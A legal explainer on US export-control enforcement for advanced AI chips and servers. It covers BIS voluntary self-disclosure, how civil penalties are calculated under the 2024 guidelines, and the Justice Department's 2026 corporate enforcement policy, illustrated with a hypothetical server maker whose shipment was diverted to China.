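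The full account must describe each kind of violation and explain when and how it happened. It gives licence numbers, the quantity, value and classification of the items, and any mitigating circumstances. It should also explain how the company carried out its review and what it has done to prevent a repeat. The company attaches supporting documents, such as licences, shipping papers, invoices, emails and internal memoranda, and keeps the rest in case OEE requests them. An official with authority to bind the company certifies that everything in the disclosure is true to the best of their knowledge.

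The account must also give the full names and addresses of everyone involved in the violations, at home or abroad. A company that discloses a diversion therefore has to report on its customer too. For the second shipment, the server maker must identify the Japanese customer, the freight company and, if it knows, whoever received the servers in China.

### What OEE can do with a disclosure

OEE generally resolves a minor case within 60 days by taking no action or sending a warning letter. It investigates significant cases, with no fixed deadline. These can end the same way or lead to a settlement, formal charges or a referral to the Justice Department. The proposed charging letter that opens settlement talks is not public, but since June 2022 BIS has published formal charging letters as soon as it files them with an administrative law judge.

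A settlement need not involve a fine. If a violation deserves more than a warning but was not egregious and did not seriously harm national security, BIS can impose a denial order and suspend it on conditions such as staff training and a better compliance programme. The company can keep exporting as long as it meets the conditions. Sellers of advanced chips cannot count on this outcome, because the government restricts those chips on national security grounds. If BIS does seek a fine, disclosure lowers the base penalty from which OEE starts.

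### Permission to deal with the goods

Disclosing a violation can immediately make it legally risky for a company to handle the goods involved. Once the company has told the government that the goods may have left the country unlawfully, it can hardly deny knowing this if it goes on to repair, store or sell them. Section 764.2(e), which bans dealing in diverted goods, would then apply.

Section 764.5(g) lets a company that is filing a disclosure ask the Office of Exporter Services, another part of BIS, for permission to do things that the ban would otherwise prohibit. The request must identify the goods, the violation and the parties, and specify each activity the company wants to carry out. BIS stresses this last requirement, so a company that asks only to store a batch of servers should not assume that it may also repair them. The office consults OEE and considers the licensing policy that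 applies to the underlying violation. Permission to keep servicing AI servers at a company on the Entity List would presumably be hard to get.

If BIS agrees, the permitted activities no longer break the ban. The permission does not excuse the original violation or replace any licence the company needs to move the goods to another country or user.

Until 2024, only a company that had filed a self-disclosure could make such a request. Now any person may notify OEE of a violation and ask for permission. This helps those who innocently acquire diverted goods, such as a Malaysian data centre that buys used servers and later learns they were diverted from the United States. BIS will not label the notice a self-disclosure if the data centre believes it did nothing wrong and does not want that label.

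The data centre has to tell OEE how the violation occurred and who was involved, just as a discloser would, so its request for permission is also a report on its supplier. If that report leads to an inquiry before the supplier has disclosed the violation, the supplier can no longer get disclosure credit. A seller that hopes to conceal a diversion therefore has to consider that anyone who later needs permission to use, repair or resell the machines may report it.

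Returning goods to the United States is simpler. Once someone has disclosed the unlawful export under section 764.5, the person bringing the item back need only notify OEE's director. When BIS adopted this provision, it explained that it wanted to spare companies and its own staff the paperwork. The regulation is clear, but BIS's own summaries don't reflect it. BIS's press release *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) describes a request for permission, and the agency's website still says only that OEE will normally recommend approval.

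The server maker could therefore notify OEE, bring a diverted machine back to a workshop in California and repair it there without further permission under section 764.5(g). To send it abroad again, the company would need whatever licence the EAR normally require.

### Lawyers' doubts and BIS's answers

Lawyers who advise exporters weigh disclosure case by case. An article on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog called it "a fact-dependent decision" even after the 2024 rule made staying silent riskier.

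One reason companies hesitate to disclose is the cost of a five-year review of export transactions, which can occupy lawyers and staff for months and may uncover violations that nobody suspected. BIS accepts a short report to reduce this burden, but only for minor violations, so it doesn't help a chip seller with a diversion problem. Vinson & Elkins nevertheless observe that many companies routinely disclose even trivial mistakes. An undisclosed mistake can cause trouble years later, when the company needs to service or resell the item but is barred from dealing in unlawfully exported goods.

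Companies also worry that they will be fined even if they disclose a violation. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke sees this risk in the Exyte case, in which the company disclosed its violations and still paid a penalty. The firm thinks the risk is greatest when a case involves semiconductors, Russia or the Entity List and the company's compliance programme was weak. It warns that if BIS grows more aggressive towards companies that disclose, more of them may deal with violations internally.

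BIS has mostly offered assurances rather than guarantees to companies that disclose violations. Axelrod promised in 2022 that they would get "significant credit" for coming forward. Winston & Strawn's *New Export Control Enforcement Guidance from BIS* reports that, in older guidance, BIS put the share of disclosures that had led to a civil penalty at less than 3 percent. A chip seller should take little comfort from that figure, which dates from when the fixed maximum penalty was $250,000 and covers all disclosures, however trivial. The chance of a fine for sending AI servers to China is surely much higher than the average.

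The risk of prosecution is harder for BIS to address. Axelrod simply warned companies that to qualify for leniency from the Justice Department, they would have to disclose to it as well. The German engineering company Bosch disclosed to both and avoided prosecution over exports to the Chinese technology company Huawei, although it still paid BIS about $36 million, half the value of the exports (Holland & Knight, 2026).

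In a 2023 compliance note issued with the Justice and Treasury Departments, BIS also told hesitant companies that they "cannot sidestep" the question of whether to disclose, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Feds Again Encourage Self-Disclosure of Export Control and Sanctions Violations*.

Some evidence suggests that companies responded to the new policies. When Axelrod issued his April 2023 memorandum, BIS had seen no material change in the number of disclosures since the two tracks began, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. By September 2024, BIS was reporting that disclosures of significant violations were nearly 30 percent higher in the twelve months after it announced its policies than in the twelve months before. Tips from industry that produced usable leads had risen by nearly 20 percent.

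These figures suggest that penalising silence may have done more to encourage disclosure than speeding up minor cases did. But BIS did not publish the underlying numbers or make clear which of its three announcements it was measuring from. It had also imposed sweeping new controls on Russia and China in 2022, so companies had many more rules to follow and more violations to disclose.

### Whether the procedure has changed since 2024

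The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have changed the disclosure procedure in 2025 or 2026. The January 2025 text of section 764.5, in BIS's *Voluntary self-disclosure*, matches the version in force in December 2025, and both list September 2024 as the latest amendment. BIS's November 2026 rule on advanced chips and data centres amended ten parts of the Export Administration Regulations, but not Part 764, which contains the disclosure procedure, or Part 766, which contains the penalty guidelines.

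Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of the administration's first year and a half, with heavy staff turnover and less public engagement than usual. Peters did not mention self-disclosure in written testimony to Congress in February 2026.

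## How the Commerce Department calculates a civil penalty

OEE now has the server maker's full account, including the sales manager's release of the second batch. If OEE wants a fine, it follows the penalty guidelines, which BIS last rewrote in September 2024. They form Supplement No. 1 to Part 766 of the EAR, BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, and apply to cases that settle. The calculation has five steps:

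1. OEE decides whether the violation calls for a fine at all.
2. OEE's director decides whether the case is egregious, meaning particularly serious.
3. That decision, together with whether the company disclosed the violation, puts the case in one of four boxes. Each box has a ceiling for the base penalty, the amount from which OEE starts.
4. OEE chooses a base penalty and moves it up or down for aggravating and mitigating factors.
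5. OEE stops if it reaches the statutory maximum.

Only the third and fifth steps involve arithmetic. The rest depend on OEE's judgment, and so does most of the final figure.

### Cases that end without a fine

OEE can often close a case with a no-action letter or a warning if the violation resulted from an isolated mistake, a good-faith misreading of the rules or simple carelessness, and there are no aggravating factors. Companies that disclose have a small advantage because OEE always sends them a letter if it decides to take no action, whereas a company that did not disclose may never hear that its case is over. OEE can reopen a case after a no-action letter or a warning if it learns something new.

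In August 2022 BIS reached its first settlement with a suspended denial order and no fine. The case involved an attempt by an exporter named Gracia to send controlled items to Mexico without a licence. He accepted a two-year suspended denial of his export privileges, a twelve-month audit of his company's compliance programme and a training course. In June 2024 BIS settled on similar terms with Indiana University, which had disclosed its violations. The university had to train its administrators and give two presentations about the case, one of them to export control staff from other universities.

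When BIS added these settlements to the guidelines, it said it preferred them for low-value violations with few aggravating factors, where a fine might be too small to deter anyone. A chip seller is more likely to get similar conditions on top of a fine. Applied Materials, for example, agreed to a $252 million penalty, two annual audits and continued training, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*.

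OEE may suspend or defer payment for a company that has trouble affording its fine. If the company then breaks the settlement terms, OEE can demand the full amount.

### What makes a case egregious

BIS defines an egregious case as "a particularly serious violation of the law calling for a strong enforcement response". A company has little to argue with in that definition, so the dispute will usually be about the three factors that the director must emphasise. Factor A is wilful or reckless conduct, Factor B is how much the company's managers knew about the conduct, and Factor C is the harm to the aims of the export controls, such as national security.

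The awareness factor is broader than the EAR's definition of knowledge, which carelessness alone does not meet. When OEE sets a penalty, it also considers whether the seller should have known from readily available information and a reasonable amount of checking. A careless seller might therefore avoid a charge that requires knowledge but still pay a larger penalty for the unlicensed export.

The server maker would struggle with all three factors. Its sales manager knew about the first diversion and still released more servers, which looks at least reckless. OEE focuses on what supervisors and managers in the relevant business unit knew, so the company can't dismiss the manager as a junior employee acting alone. It could point out that senior executives did not know, but OEE would then ask whether those executives had set up any oversight to catch such violations.

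By contrast, the first two factors may help a seller that misread a corporate chart and missed the buyer's Chinese parent, because nobody there knew of a violation or ignored a warning. The harm factor probably won't help. OEE considers how sensitive the item is, why the government controls it, what restrictions apply to the recipient and whether BIS would normally have licensed the sale. If an advanced AI server ends up in China without a licence, most of these considerations weigh against the seller. The guidelines do not specify how many factors make a case egregious, so harm alone might be enough.

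Until 2024, the assistant secretary for export enforcement had to agree before OEE could treat a case as egregious. OEE's director now decides alone. BIS considered the second approval unnecessary because the assistant secretary already signs the final order in every settlement, but by then the director's decision has shaped the whole negotiation. Earlier in the process, an Administrative Case Review Board advises the assistant secretary at important stages of a case. BIS says one of the board's main goals is to keep enforcement positions consistent and fair.

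When Axelrod changed BIS's enforcement programme in 2022, he promised to apply the existing guidelines "aggressively and uniformly" so that OEE would treat all appropriate cases as egregious, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance*.

The egregiousness test contains a drafting error that could matter to a company that did not disclose a violation. The director must generally give substantial weight to factors A, B and C and to factor D, which is labeled in the test as "individual characteristics". Until 2024, factor D covered a company's individual characteristics, such as its size, experience and record. BIS then replaced factor D with failure to disclose and moved individual characteristics to factor E, but as of June 2026 it had not updated the test.

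If the letter is correct, a deliberate decision not to disclose can help make a case egregious. If the name is correct, the director should look instead at things like the company's past violations. BIS probably meant the name, since it also used an outdated letter elsewhere. It describes exceptional cooperation as going beyond the steps in factor F, which used to cover remedial measures and now covers the compliance programme. The practical difference may be small, because the director can consider any relevant factor and must still concentrate on factors A, B and C.

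### The four boxes applied to a $10 million sale

Suppose the server maker charged $10 million for the second batch of servers and OEE treats the sale as a single violation. The statutory maximum is twice the transaction value, or $20 million. The table shows the ceiling on the base penalty under the current guidelines and under the ones BIS replaced in September 2024.

| Type of case | Current ceiling | $10 million sale now | $10 million sale before September 2024 |
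|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, not egregious | Half the transaction value | $5 million | $125,000 |
| Not disclosed, not egregious | The transaction value | $10 million | $250,000 |
| Disclosed, egregious | Half the statutory maximum | $10 million | $10 million |
| Not disclosed, egregious | The statutory maximum | $20 million | $20 million |

For a sale of this size, disclosure halves the penalty ceiling and a finding that the violation was egregious doubles it. A company that discloses an egregious violation therefore faces the same ceiling as one that doesn't disclose a non-egregious violation. The server maker's case is probably egregious, in which case disclosure would lower its ceiling from $20 million to $10 million. If the seller that misread the corporate chart disclosed its violation, its ceiling could be $5 million.

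Whether a violation is egregious affects the penalty far more for small sales, because the statutory maximum is never less than $374,474. If a company discloses a violation involving a $20,000 component, its penalty is capped at $10,000 in an ordinary case and $187,237 in an egregious one.

OEE normally takes the transaction value from the invoice or shipping documents. If the server maker's customer resold the $10 million batch in China for $15 million, the transaction value for the server maker's violation would still be $10 million. The customer's violation would have a transaction value of $15 million and a statutory maximum penalty of $30 million. When the documents do not establish a value, OEE can use the market value of the goods or the benefit the violator got from the deal.

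Leasing equipment instead of selling it can greatly lower the ceilings, because the transaction value of a lease is generally the value of the lease, not of the equipment. A company that leased out the same servers for $4 million would have ceilings of $2 million, $4 million, $4 million and $8 million, even though the same user received the same computing power.

The gap between the egregious and non-egregious ceilings could widen. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 in April 2026 to advance the bill that would raise the statutory maximum to four times the transaction value, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). If it became law and BIS didn't change its guidelines, the two egregious ceilings in the example would rise to $20 million and $40 million. The two non-egregious ceilings would stay at $5 million and $10 million because they depend on the transaction value,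 not the statutory maximum. A disclosing company would then face a ceiling of $20 million instead of $5 million if the director called its case egregious.

### Why BIS removed the caps

The old figures in the table come from caps that BIS adopted in 2016. In non-egregious cases, the base penalty could not exceed $125,000 per violation if the company had disclosed the violation, or $250,000 if it had not, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Final Rule Revising Enforcement Guidelines* (2016) explains. The caps did not depend on the size of the sale.

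BIS gave the example of a $100 million transaction. If the violation was not egregious and the company disclosed it, the previous cap limited the penalty to $125,000. BIS argued that this was too little to deter violations or persuade companies to spend enough on compliance. Under the current guidelines, the maximum penalty for that violation is $50 million.

For less serious violations, the change raised presumptive penalties on large sales but lowered the ceiling for some small ones. Covington's *US Commerce Department Continues Revising Export Controls Enforcement and Voluntary Disclosure Policies* (2024) describes the result as an increase in presumptive penalties for some of these violations. In undisclosed cases, OEE used to take the base penalty from a schedule that rounded transaction values up, so a $100,000 sale had a base penalty of $170,000. The base penalty for that sale is now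 capped at $100,000. Most orders for AI servers are presumably too large to benefit from the lower ceiling.

Under the old rules, the total cap also depended on how a company divided its shipments. For a disclosed, non-egregious case, the cap on the server maker's $10 million order was $125,000 if it went in one consignment, but would have totaled $1.25 million if it went in ten equal consignments and OEE counted each as a violation. The ceiling is now $5 million either way, which makes more sense because the same servers reach China in both cases.

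The decision on whether a case is egregious also used to matter much more for large sales. On a $10 million sale, a finding of egregiousness once multiplied the penalty ceiling by 80, and now it only doubles it. OEE can now seek a large fine without calling a case egregious, so a company with a less serious violation has lost most of the protection it used to get from showing that its case was not egregious.

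Disclosure still halves the ceiling. But for a company that discloses a non-egregious violation in the $10 million example, the ceiling has risen fortyfold, from $125,000 to $5 million. Whether this makes disclosure more or less attractive depends on what the company thinks will happen if it does not disclose.

The change encourages the company to disclose if it expects the government to find the violation anyway, because disclosing used to lower its penalty ceiling by $125,000 and now lowers it by $5 million. If the company thinks the violation will probably stay hidden, the change discourages disclosure. It pays nothing if it stays silent and nobody discovers the violation, while the most it might have to pay after disclosing has risen by almost $5 million before any adjustment. Under the old rules, a company could disclose a large violation and resolve it for a modest and fairly certain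 sum, and managers might well have paid that just to stop worrying.

BIS wanted the rule both to deter violations and to encourage companies to disclose them. Larger penalties should make companies more careful before they ship, but they also make it more expensive to disclose a violation. BIS tried to offset this by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose as an aggravating factor, which helps only if BIS eventually learns of the violation.

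### How the factors change the base penalty

Once OEE has a base penalty, it considers the aggravating and mitigating factors, some of which have already influenced that base penalty. For instance, the sales manager's recklessness can help make the case egregious and then raise the penalty within the egregious range.

#### The company's record and compliance programme

Two general factors can count for or against a company, one of which is its individual characteristics. OEE expects more of a large, experienced exporter than of a small firm making its first foreign sale, and it compares the value of the unlawful transactions with the company's total business. It also considers past penalties, warning letters and settlements, and any criminal cases.

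OEE used to consider only the five years of a company's regulatory history before the transaction. BIS removed that limit in 2024, and the law firm Steptoe warned in *BIS Promulgates Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies of Critical Importance* that older penalties and warning letters could now count. BIS said the change would help it focus on the most relevant prior conduct, though that aim doesn't obviously require looking further back. If a company buys a business with old violations and takes reasonable steps to find, correct and disclose them, OEE typically won't hold them against the buyer in a later case.

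The other general factor is the compliance programme the company had at the time. A programme that uncovered the problem and prevented further violations counts in the company's favour. The server maker's investigation found the diversion, but nothing stopped the sales manager from releasing the second batch, so its record on this factor is mixed.

#### What can reduce the penalty

OEE gives credit for a company's remedial response. It considers whether the company stopped the conduct at once, told senior management, found the causes and looked for other violations. New controls and training also help. The server maker could strengthen its case by showing that sales staff can no longer release an order after someone has raised a concern about the customer.

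Exceptional cooperation is a separate mitigating factor. It includes promptly providing all relevant information, even records held overseas, and helping OEE investigate other parties. Since 2024, OEE has also considered whether a company's earlier report of someone else's conduct led to enforcement action. A company can earn credit by agreeing to pause the limitation period if OEE asks, but OEE does not hold a refusal against it.

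A company that reports a violation after the government has begun an inquiry may not qualify for the lower base penalty, but its cooperation and remedial work can still reduce the base penalty that applies.

The last mitigating factor is whether BIS would probably have granted a licence if the company had applied for one. BIS no longer presumes it will refuse licences to send certain chips to China, so sellers of those chips can now argue that this factor applies. They still have to show that approval was likely, which would be very hard if the buyer had concealed its identity.

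#### Other circumstances

OEE can also weigh other factors case by case. It may treat violations that came from one error as related, but repeated, unrelated violations make a denial order or a larger fine more likely. It may accept a smaller penalty from a company that is already paying substantial criminal penalties. It can also consider how a penalty would affect the behaviour of other companies in the same industry, which gives it a reason to penalize a chip seller heavily as a deterrent while stopping diversion is a government priority. It also considers whether its response is proportionate to the violation as a whole.

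### The end of fixed discounts

Until September 2024, BIS attached percentages to some mitigating factors. A first offence generally earned a 25 percent reduction and exceptional cooperation 25 to 40 percent, according to Baker McKenzie. Total mitigation usually did not exceed 75 percent, except in non-egregious cases that the company had disclosed.

A company could use these figures to make a reasonable estimate of its penalty. For example, a company that had not disclosed a non-egregious violation might have faced the old base penalty of $250,000. With no aggravating factors, a clean record and the best cooperation credit, it might have paid 65 percent less, or $87,500, if OEE added the discounts for its record and cooperation together.

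BIS removed the percentages because they had misled companies. It had published figures for some mitigating factors but none for aggravating ones, and companies wrongly assumed that they were entitled to the discounts and that nothing could offset them. BIS also thought that no set of ranges could suit every combination of facts. OEE now weighs the factors together and can lower the base penalty by any amount or raise it as far as the statutory maximum.

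The final fine can therefore exceed the ceiling shown in a box. Aggravating factors could in principle raise the penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious $10 million violation above $5 million, although a case with such strong aggravating factors would probably be egregious. OEE can never exceed the statutory maximum, which is $20 million in this example.

BIS also ended OEE's practice of suspending or deferring part of some penalties so that companies could spend the money on improving their compliance programmes. BIS now holds that companies should pay for adequate compliance themselves and generally should not expect to deduct the cost from a fine. Better controls can still count as part of the remedial response. If the server maker spends $2 million on them, OEE may reduce the penalty, but the company cannot claim a matching $2 million reduction.

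### What happens if the company refuses to settle

A company that considers OEE's offer too high can contest the case before an administrative law judge. BIS warns, however, that settlements reached after litigation begins will usually cost more than they would under the guidelines. OEE can also bring more charges than it first proposed.

The number of charges matters because the statutory maximum applies to each violation. BIS gives the example of an exporter that misclassifies an item, ships it without the required licence and, as a result, makes two false statements in its electronic export filing, for a total of three violations. In an early settlement, OEE generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction, but it reserves the right to pursue all of them if the talks fail. If OEE charged all three violations on a $10 million sale, the theoretical maximum would be $60 million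 instead of $20 million.

OEE would be unlikely to get close to that for what began as a single mistake. Still, the possibility gives the company a strong reason to settle early, and OEE does not have to offer any particular terms.

### Discretion against predictability

In 2016 BIS wanted its penalties to be more predictable and more consistent with those of the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces US sanctions. By 2024 its priority had changed, and in its press release it promoted the new rule as giving it "increased flexibility". On its website, however, BIS says the same guidelines promote "greater transparency and predictability".

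Anyone with an invoice can now work out the four penalty ceilings without looking up a schedule or applying a cap. But it has become much harder to predict how far below the ceiling a fine will fall. In a non-egregious case that a company had disclosed, the base penalty used to be half the transaction value, subject to the cap. It is now any amount up to half the transaction value, and there are no published percentages for the steps that follow.

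BIS has a good argument for removing the caps, which made little sense for transactions worth tens of millions of dollars. Its argument for removing the percentages is weaker. If companies were ignoring the aggravating factors, BIS could have published ranges for those as well, or stated that these factors could cancel a discount. It could have raised the caps and still told companies roughly how much cooperation would reduce a penalty.

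This discretion can help companies, because OEE no longer has to start from a fixed amount and can choose a base penalty close to zero for a sympathetic case. Thompson Hine, however, took BIS's wider discretion as a sign of a "renewed aggressive posture", and a cautious company would probably plan for one.

The uncertainty is most awkward for a company still deciding whether to disclose. It may not know how many shipments are involved or what its managers knew, and the director has not decided whether the case is egregious. If it disclosed a $10 million violation, the base penalty could be anywhere from almost nothing to $10 million. The company can look for similar cases that BIS has settled, but BIS does not promise to offer the same terms again. BIS also cautions that settlements covering both civil and criminal charges may be "of limited utility as precedent".

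## When the Justice Department declines to prosecute a company that discloses

Even if the server maker settles with BIS, the Justice Department can still charge it with a crime. Its sales manager released the second batch of servers after learning where the first had gone. If he knew this was unlawful, he acted wilfully. A company can be criminally liable for what an employee does on the job at least partly for the company's benefit. The server maker therefore also has to consider disclosing to prosecutors.

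The best result a company that discloses can hope for is a declination, in which prosecutors decide not to charge it, usually on condition that it gives up its profits from the violation. A non-prosecution agreement is less attractive because prosecutors hold off on charges only as long as the company keeps a set of promises, often for several years. Until March 2026, an exporter that disclosed a crime, cooperated and fixed the problems that led to it could expect a non-prosecution agreement. Under the Justice Department's new Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP), it can expect a declination unless there are aggravating circumstances.

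### How the National Security Division treated exporters before 2026

The National Security Division (NSD) first published a policy on corporate disclosure in 2016 and revised it in 2019, 2023 and 2024. According to *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, by three Covington lawyers (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026), each version was more lenient than the last, but NSD always offered less than other parts of the department did. NSD justified this by saying that export control and sanctions violations differ from other corporate crimes because they harm, or could harm, national security.

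On 15 September 2022, the deputy attorney general told every part of the Justice Department that prosecutes companies to review its disclosure policy, or to write and publish one if it had none, according to the department's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* for US attorneys' offices. NSD already had a policy and issued a new version on 1 March 2023. Companies had to disclose to NSD before an imminent threat of exposure or a government investigation, and share all the relevant non-privileged facts they knew at the time. BIS said in a 2023 compliance note, issued with the Justice and Treasury Departments, that a disclosure made only to a regulator did not qualify.

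Under the 7 March 2024 version of the corporate enforcement policy of the National Security Division (NSD), a company that met NSD's conditions would generally get a non-prosecution agreement and pay no fine if there were no aggravating factors, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Second Declination Under Corporate Enforcement Policy*. NSD could decline to prosecute instead, but it did not promise to.

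The 2024 version was more generous to buyers. NSD presumed that it would decline to prosecute a company that bought another business, found violations there and disclosed them. The presumption did not cover the acquired business. This gave buyers a reason to search the records of a business they had just bought, since disclosing any violations they found was unlikely to lead to charges against them.

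### Four public cases in ten years

Fagell and colleagues count only four public resolutions under the various versions of NSD's policy. The first was a 2021 non-prosecution agreement with the software company SAP, which admitted to making several million dollars in profit by supplying US-controlled software and services to Iran.

NSD issued its first declination in May 2024 to Sigma-Aldrich, a biochemical company that trades as MilliporeSigma, after an employee helped divert the company's products (JD Supra). Kini, O'Neil and colleagues concluded in *DOJ National Security Division Issues First-Ever Declination Under Enforcement Policy* that early reporting could spare a company prosecution even in a national security case. They also warned companies about outsiders who falsely claim to belong to a legitimate institution to get round export controls. Chip sellers face a similar problem with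 customers that pose as data-centre operators.

The Universities Space Research Association (USRA), a nonprofit contractor to NASA, received the second declination in 2025. According to Legal Newsline, USRA disclosed the case to NSD only after NASA had asked about sales of software licences, USRA had investigated, and an employee had confessed. The case included dealings with a university on the Entity List. USRA also compensated the government for its losses and tightened its internal controls.

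The Department of Justice treated this as a voluntary self-disclosure and used its discretion to decline prosecution, a more lenient outcome than the non-prosecution agreement its policy promised. The case suggests that a company can still receive credit for disclosing what it discovers while answering an agency's questions. Waiting for those questions would still be risky, because an agency that already suspects a crime may open an investigation before the company has learned anything worth disclosing.

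A company that profited from its violation can learn little from either declination. Fagell and colleagues describe both recipients as more like victims of fraud by their own employees. Neither had unlawful gains, and the national security stakes were relatively low.

The fourth case tested the protection for acquirers. White Deer, a private equity firm, had recently bought Unicat, which admitted to unlawfully selling catalysts for oil refining and steel production to customers in Iran, Venezuela and Cuba. In 2025 NSD declined to prosecute White Deer and gave Unicat a non-prosecution agreement, as the 2024 policy had led both to expect. White Deer still bore some of the consequences because it owned the company that had to keep the agreement.

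The server maker has more in common with SAP and Unicat than with the other two organisations. Its sales manager was not stealing from it, and it received $10 million for the second batch. Under NSD's old policy, it would probably have received a non-prosecution agreement at best.

### One policy for the whole department

The department took the text of its new policy from the Criminal Division, which prosecutes crimes such as fraud and foreign bribery. In May 2025 the division revised its *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, which applied only to the division's own cases. The revision narrowed the aggravating factors that could keep a company from receiving a declination, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

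On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice extended this policy, with small changes, to every corporate criminal case except antitrust cases. The department announced that the extended policy superseded all policies of individual components and US attorneys' offices. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) lists NSD's policy among those replaced.

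Under the CEP, prosecutors "will" decline to charge a company if four conditions are met. The company must voluntarily disclose the misconduct to an appropriate criminal component of the department, cooperate fully, and remediate the misconduct in good time, and there must be no aggravating circumstances. The word "will" gives prosecutors much less discretion than NSD's old presumption did.

Steptoe calls the change from a non-prosecution agreement to a declination "materially more favorable" for exporters. The change may save companies little money immediately, because NSD already waived the fine for those that met its conditions. The greater benefit is that a company has no agreement to breach, whereas one under a non-prosecution agreement can still face charges if it breaks its promises. SAP and Unicat, which both had non-prosecution agreements, also had to admit what they had done.

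The new policy also helps acquired businesses, because it promises a declination to any company that meets the four conditions. A company in Unicat's position no longer starts with a weaker presumption than its buyer.

### When a disclosure counts as voluntary and timely

To qualify as a voluntary self-disclosure, according to Davis Polk (2026), a disclosure must be made in good faith, and the company must have no existing obligation to disclose the misconduct to the department. The department must not already know about the misconduct. The company must also come forward before there is an imminent threat of exposure or a government investigation, and within a "reasonably prompt" time after learning of the misconduct. The company has to show that it was quick enough, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

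The CEP sets no general deadline in days for disclosure. A company needs enough information to make a meaningful disclosure, but the government may learn of the misconduct while the company gathers more (DLA Piper, 2026). A company does not have to finish investigating before it discloses. NSD accepted Bosch's disclosure as timely while the company's internal investigation was still under way.

These tests are stricter than BIS's about timing. A company loses disclosure credit at BIS only if a US agency has both learned of the violation from someone else and begun an inquiry, whereas a threat of exposure or investigation is enough to rule out a declination at the Justice Department. If a newspaper is about to report that the server maker's machines are in China, the company may be too late for a declination even if it can still get credit from BIS.

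The condition about existing obligations could have been a problem for chip sellers, who have to make a growing number of mandatory reports to BIS. NSD's 2023 policy excluded disclosures that a company had any other legal obligation to make. As Davis Polk describe the new test, only an obligation to disclose to the Justice Department disqualifies a disclosure. A distributor that has to correct a statement in a BIS licence application should therefore still be able to make a voluntary disclosure to prosecutors about the same shipment.

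#### The 120-day exception for whistleblower reports

An employee may report misconduct both to the company and to the Justice Department, under a pilot programme that pays whistleblowers. The company's own disclosure would then normally come too late, because the department would already know about the misconduct. The CEP makes an exception if the company reports the misconduct as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after receiving the employee's internal report, and meets all the other requirements.

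Suppose a warehouse supervisor tells the server maker's compliance officer about the second batch on 1 March, and tells prosecutors two weeks later. The company has until 29 June at the latest to report itself, 120 days after the supervisor told the compliance officer. Under the Criminal Division's 2025 policy, a company could wait until the last week of the 120 days, but now prosecutors can ask why it did not come forward sooner.

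The exception doesn't protect the company's credit at BIS. If prosecutors pass the supervisor's information to OEE and it opens an inquiry in April, a disclosure in June could still earn a declination but would come too late for the lower base penalty. A company that receives such a report should assume it has much less than 120 days to disclose.

### Whether a report to BIS is enough

Law firms summarise this part of the CEP differently. Kelley Drye (2026) tells clients that a disclosure made only to a regulatory agency "will not suffice", while Baker Donelson points out that a company might still qualify for a declination or non-prosecution agreement in appropriate circumstances.

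The policy's wording, reproduced in WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026), supports the second reading. Disclosures made only to federal regulators "generally do not qualify", but those made in good faith "may qualify if appropriate under the circumstances". The department has discretion to decide this on the facts of each case. Even when such a disclosure doesn't qualify, prosecutors may consider it as part of the company's cooperation and remediation.

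The rule is slightly more lenient than NSD's 2023 policy, which excluded all disclosures made only to a regulator. The exception might help a company that reported what looked like a careless mistake to BIS and only later found evidence of a crime, but it would be harder to justify for a company that already suspected wilful conduct and hoped to deal only with the regulator. JD Supra's *Closing the gap* describes the rule as an attempt to stop companies from seeking a more lenient agency outside the department.

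The order of filing also matters. If the server maker reports to BIS in March and to NSD in May, OEE may tell prosecutors about the misconduct before the company does. The company would then depend on the prosecutors' discretion for credit it could have secured by filing with both on the same day.

#### Where to file

On 30 March 2026, NSD published a notice confirming that the CEP applies to its cases and asking companies to send disclosures to its dedicated email address. The notice covers potential crimes under the main export control and sanctions statutes, including ECRA (Baker McKenzie). It also mentions financing terrorist organisations and crimes connected with the government's national security reviews of foreign investment and telecommunications.

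Cleary Gottlieb's *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026) presents the notice as NSD's claim that companies should submit such disclosures to NSD. A company that goes to the wrong office does not automatically lose credit, because a good-faith disclosure to one criminal component still counts if the case later moves to another. For instance, the server maker might first contact a US attorney's office that its lawyers know well.

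The division of authority between NSD and those offices is less clear. The CEP allows the relevant assistant attorney general "and/or" the US attorney to approve a resolution. Fagell and colleagues think this leaves open how much say a US attorney has in a national security case. It seems safer to file with NSD and also tell the local office if it is likely to be involved.

In the notice, NSD also placed companies and their staff "at the forefront" of defending US national security. Olivia Winkler, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told readers that this was an assignment, not a compliment. However, the statement creates no new legal duty, and disclosure to the Justice Department remains voluntary unless another rule requires it.

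### Cooperation, remediation and giving up profits

To cooperate fully, a company must hand over all relevant facts and evidence that legal privilege does not protect, including facts about everyone involved, inside or outside the company and whatever their rank. The server maker would have to tell prosecutors what it knew about its sales manager, a vice-president who had encouraged him, and its Japanese customer. The department wants this information mainly so that it can prosecute individuals, and a declination for the company does not protect them.

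Prosecutors may ask a company to postpone its own interviews so that they can speak to a witness first. This can conflict with the company's other obligations. If NSD asked the server maker to postpone interviewing the sales manager, the 180 days the company has to submit its full account to OEE would keep running, and the company might have to ask OEE for an extension. The CEP does not stop a company from meeting its legal obligations, but if doing so could interfere with the investigation, the company should warn the department early enough for it to respond.

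The department considers a company's size, sophistication and finances when it assesses cooperation. Under the Criminal Division's 2025 policy, a company that said its finances limited its cooperation had to prove it. The new wording should help small chip resellers, which can't afford to search and translate as many records as a multinational.

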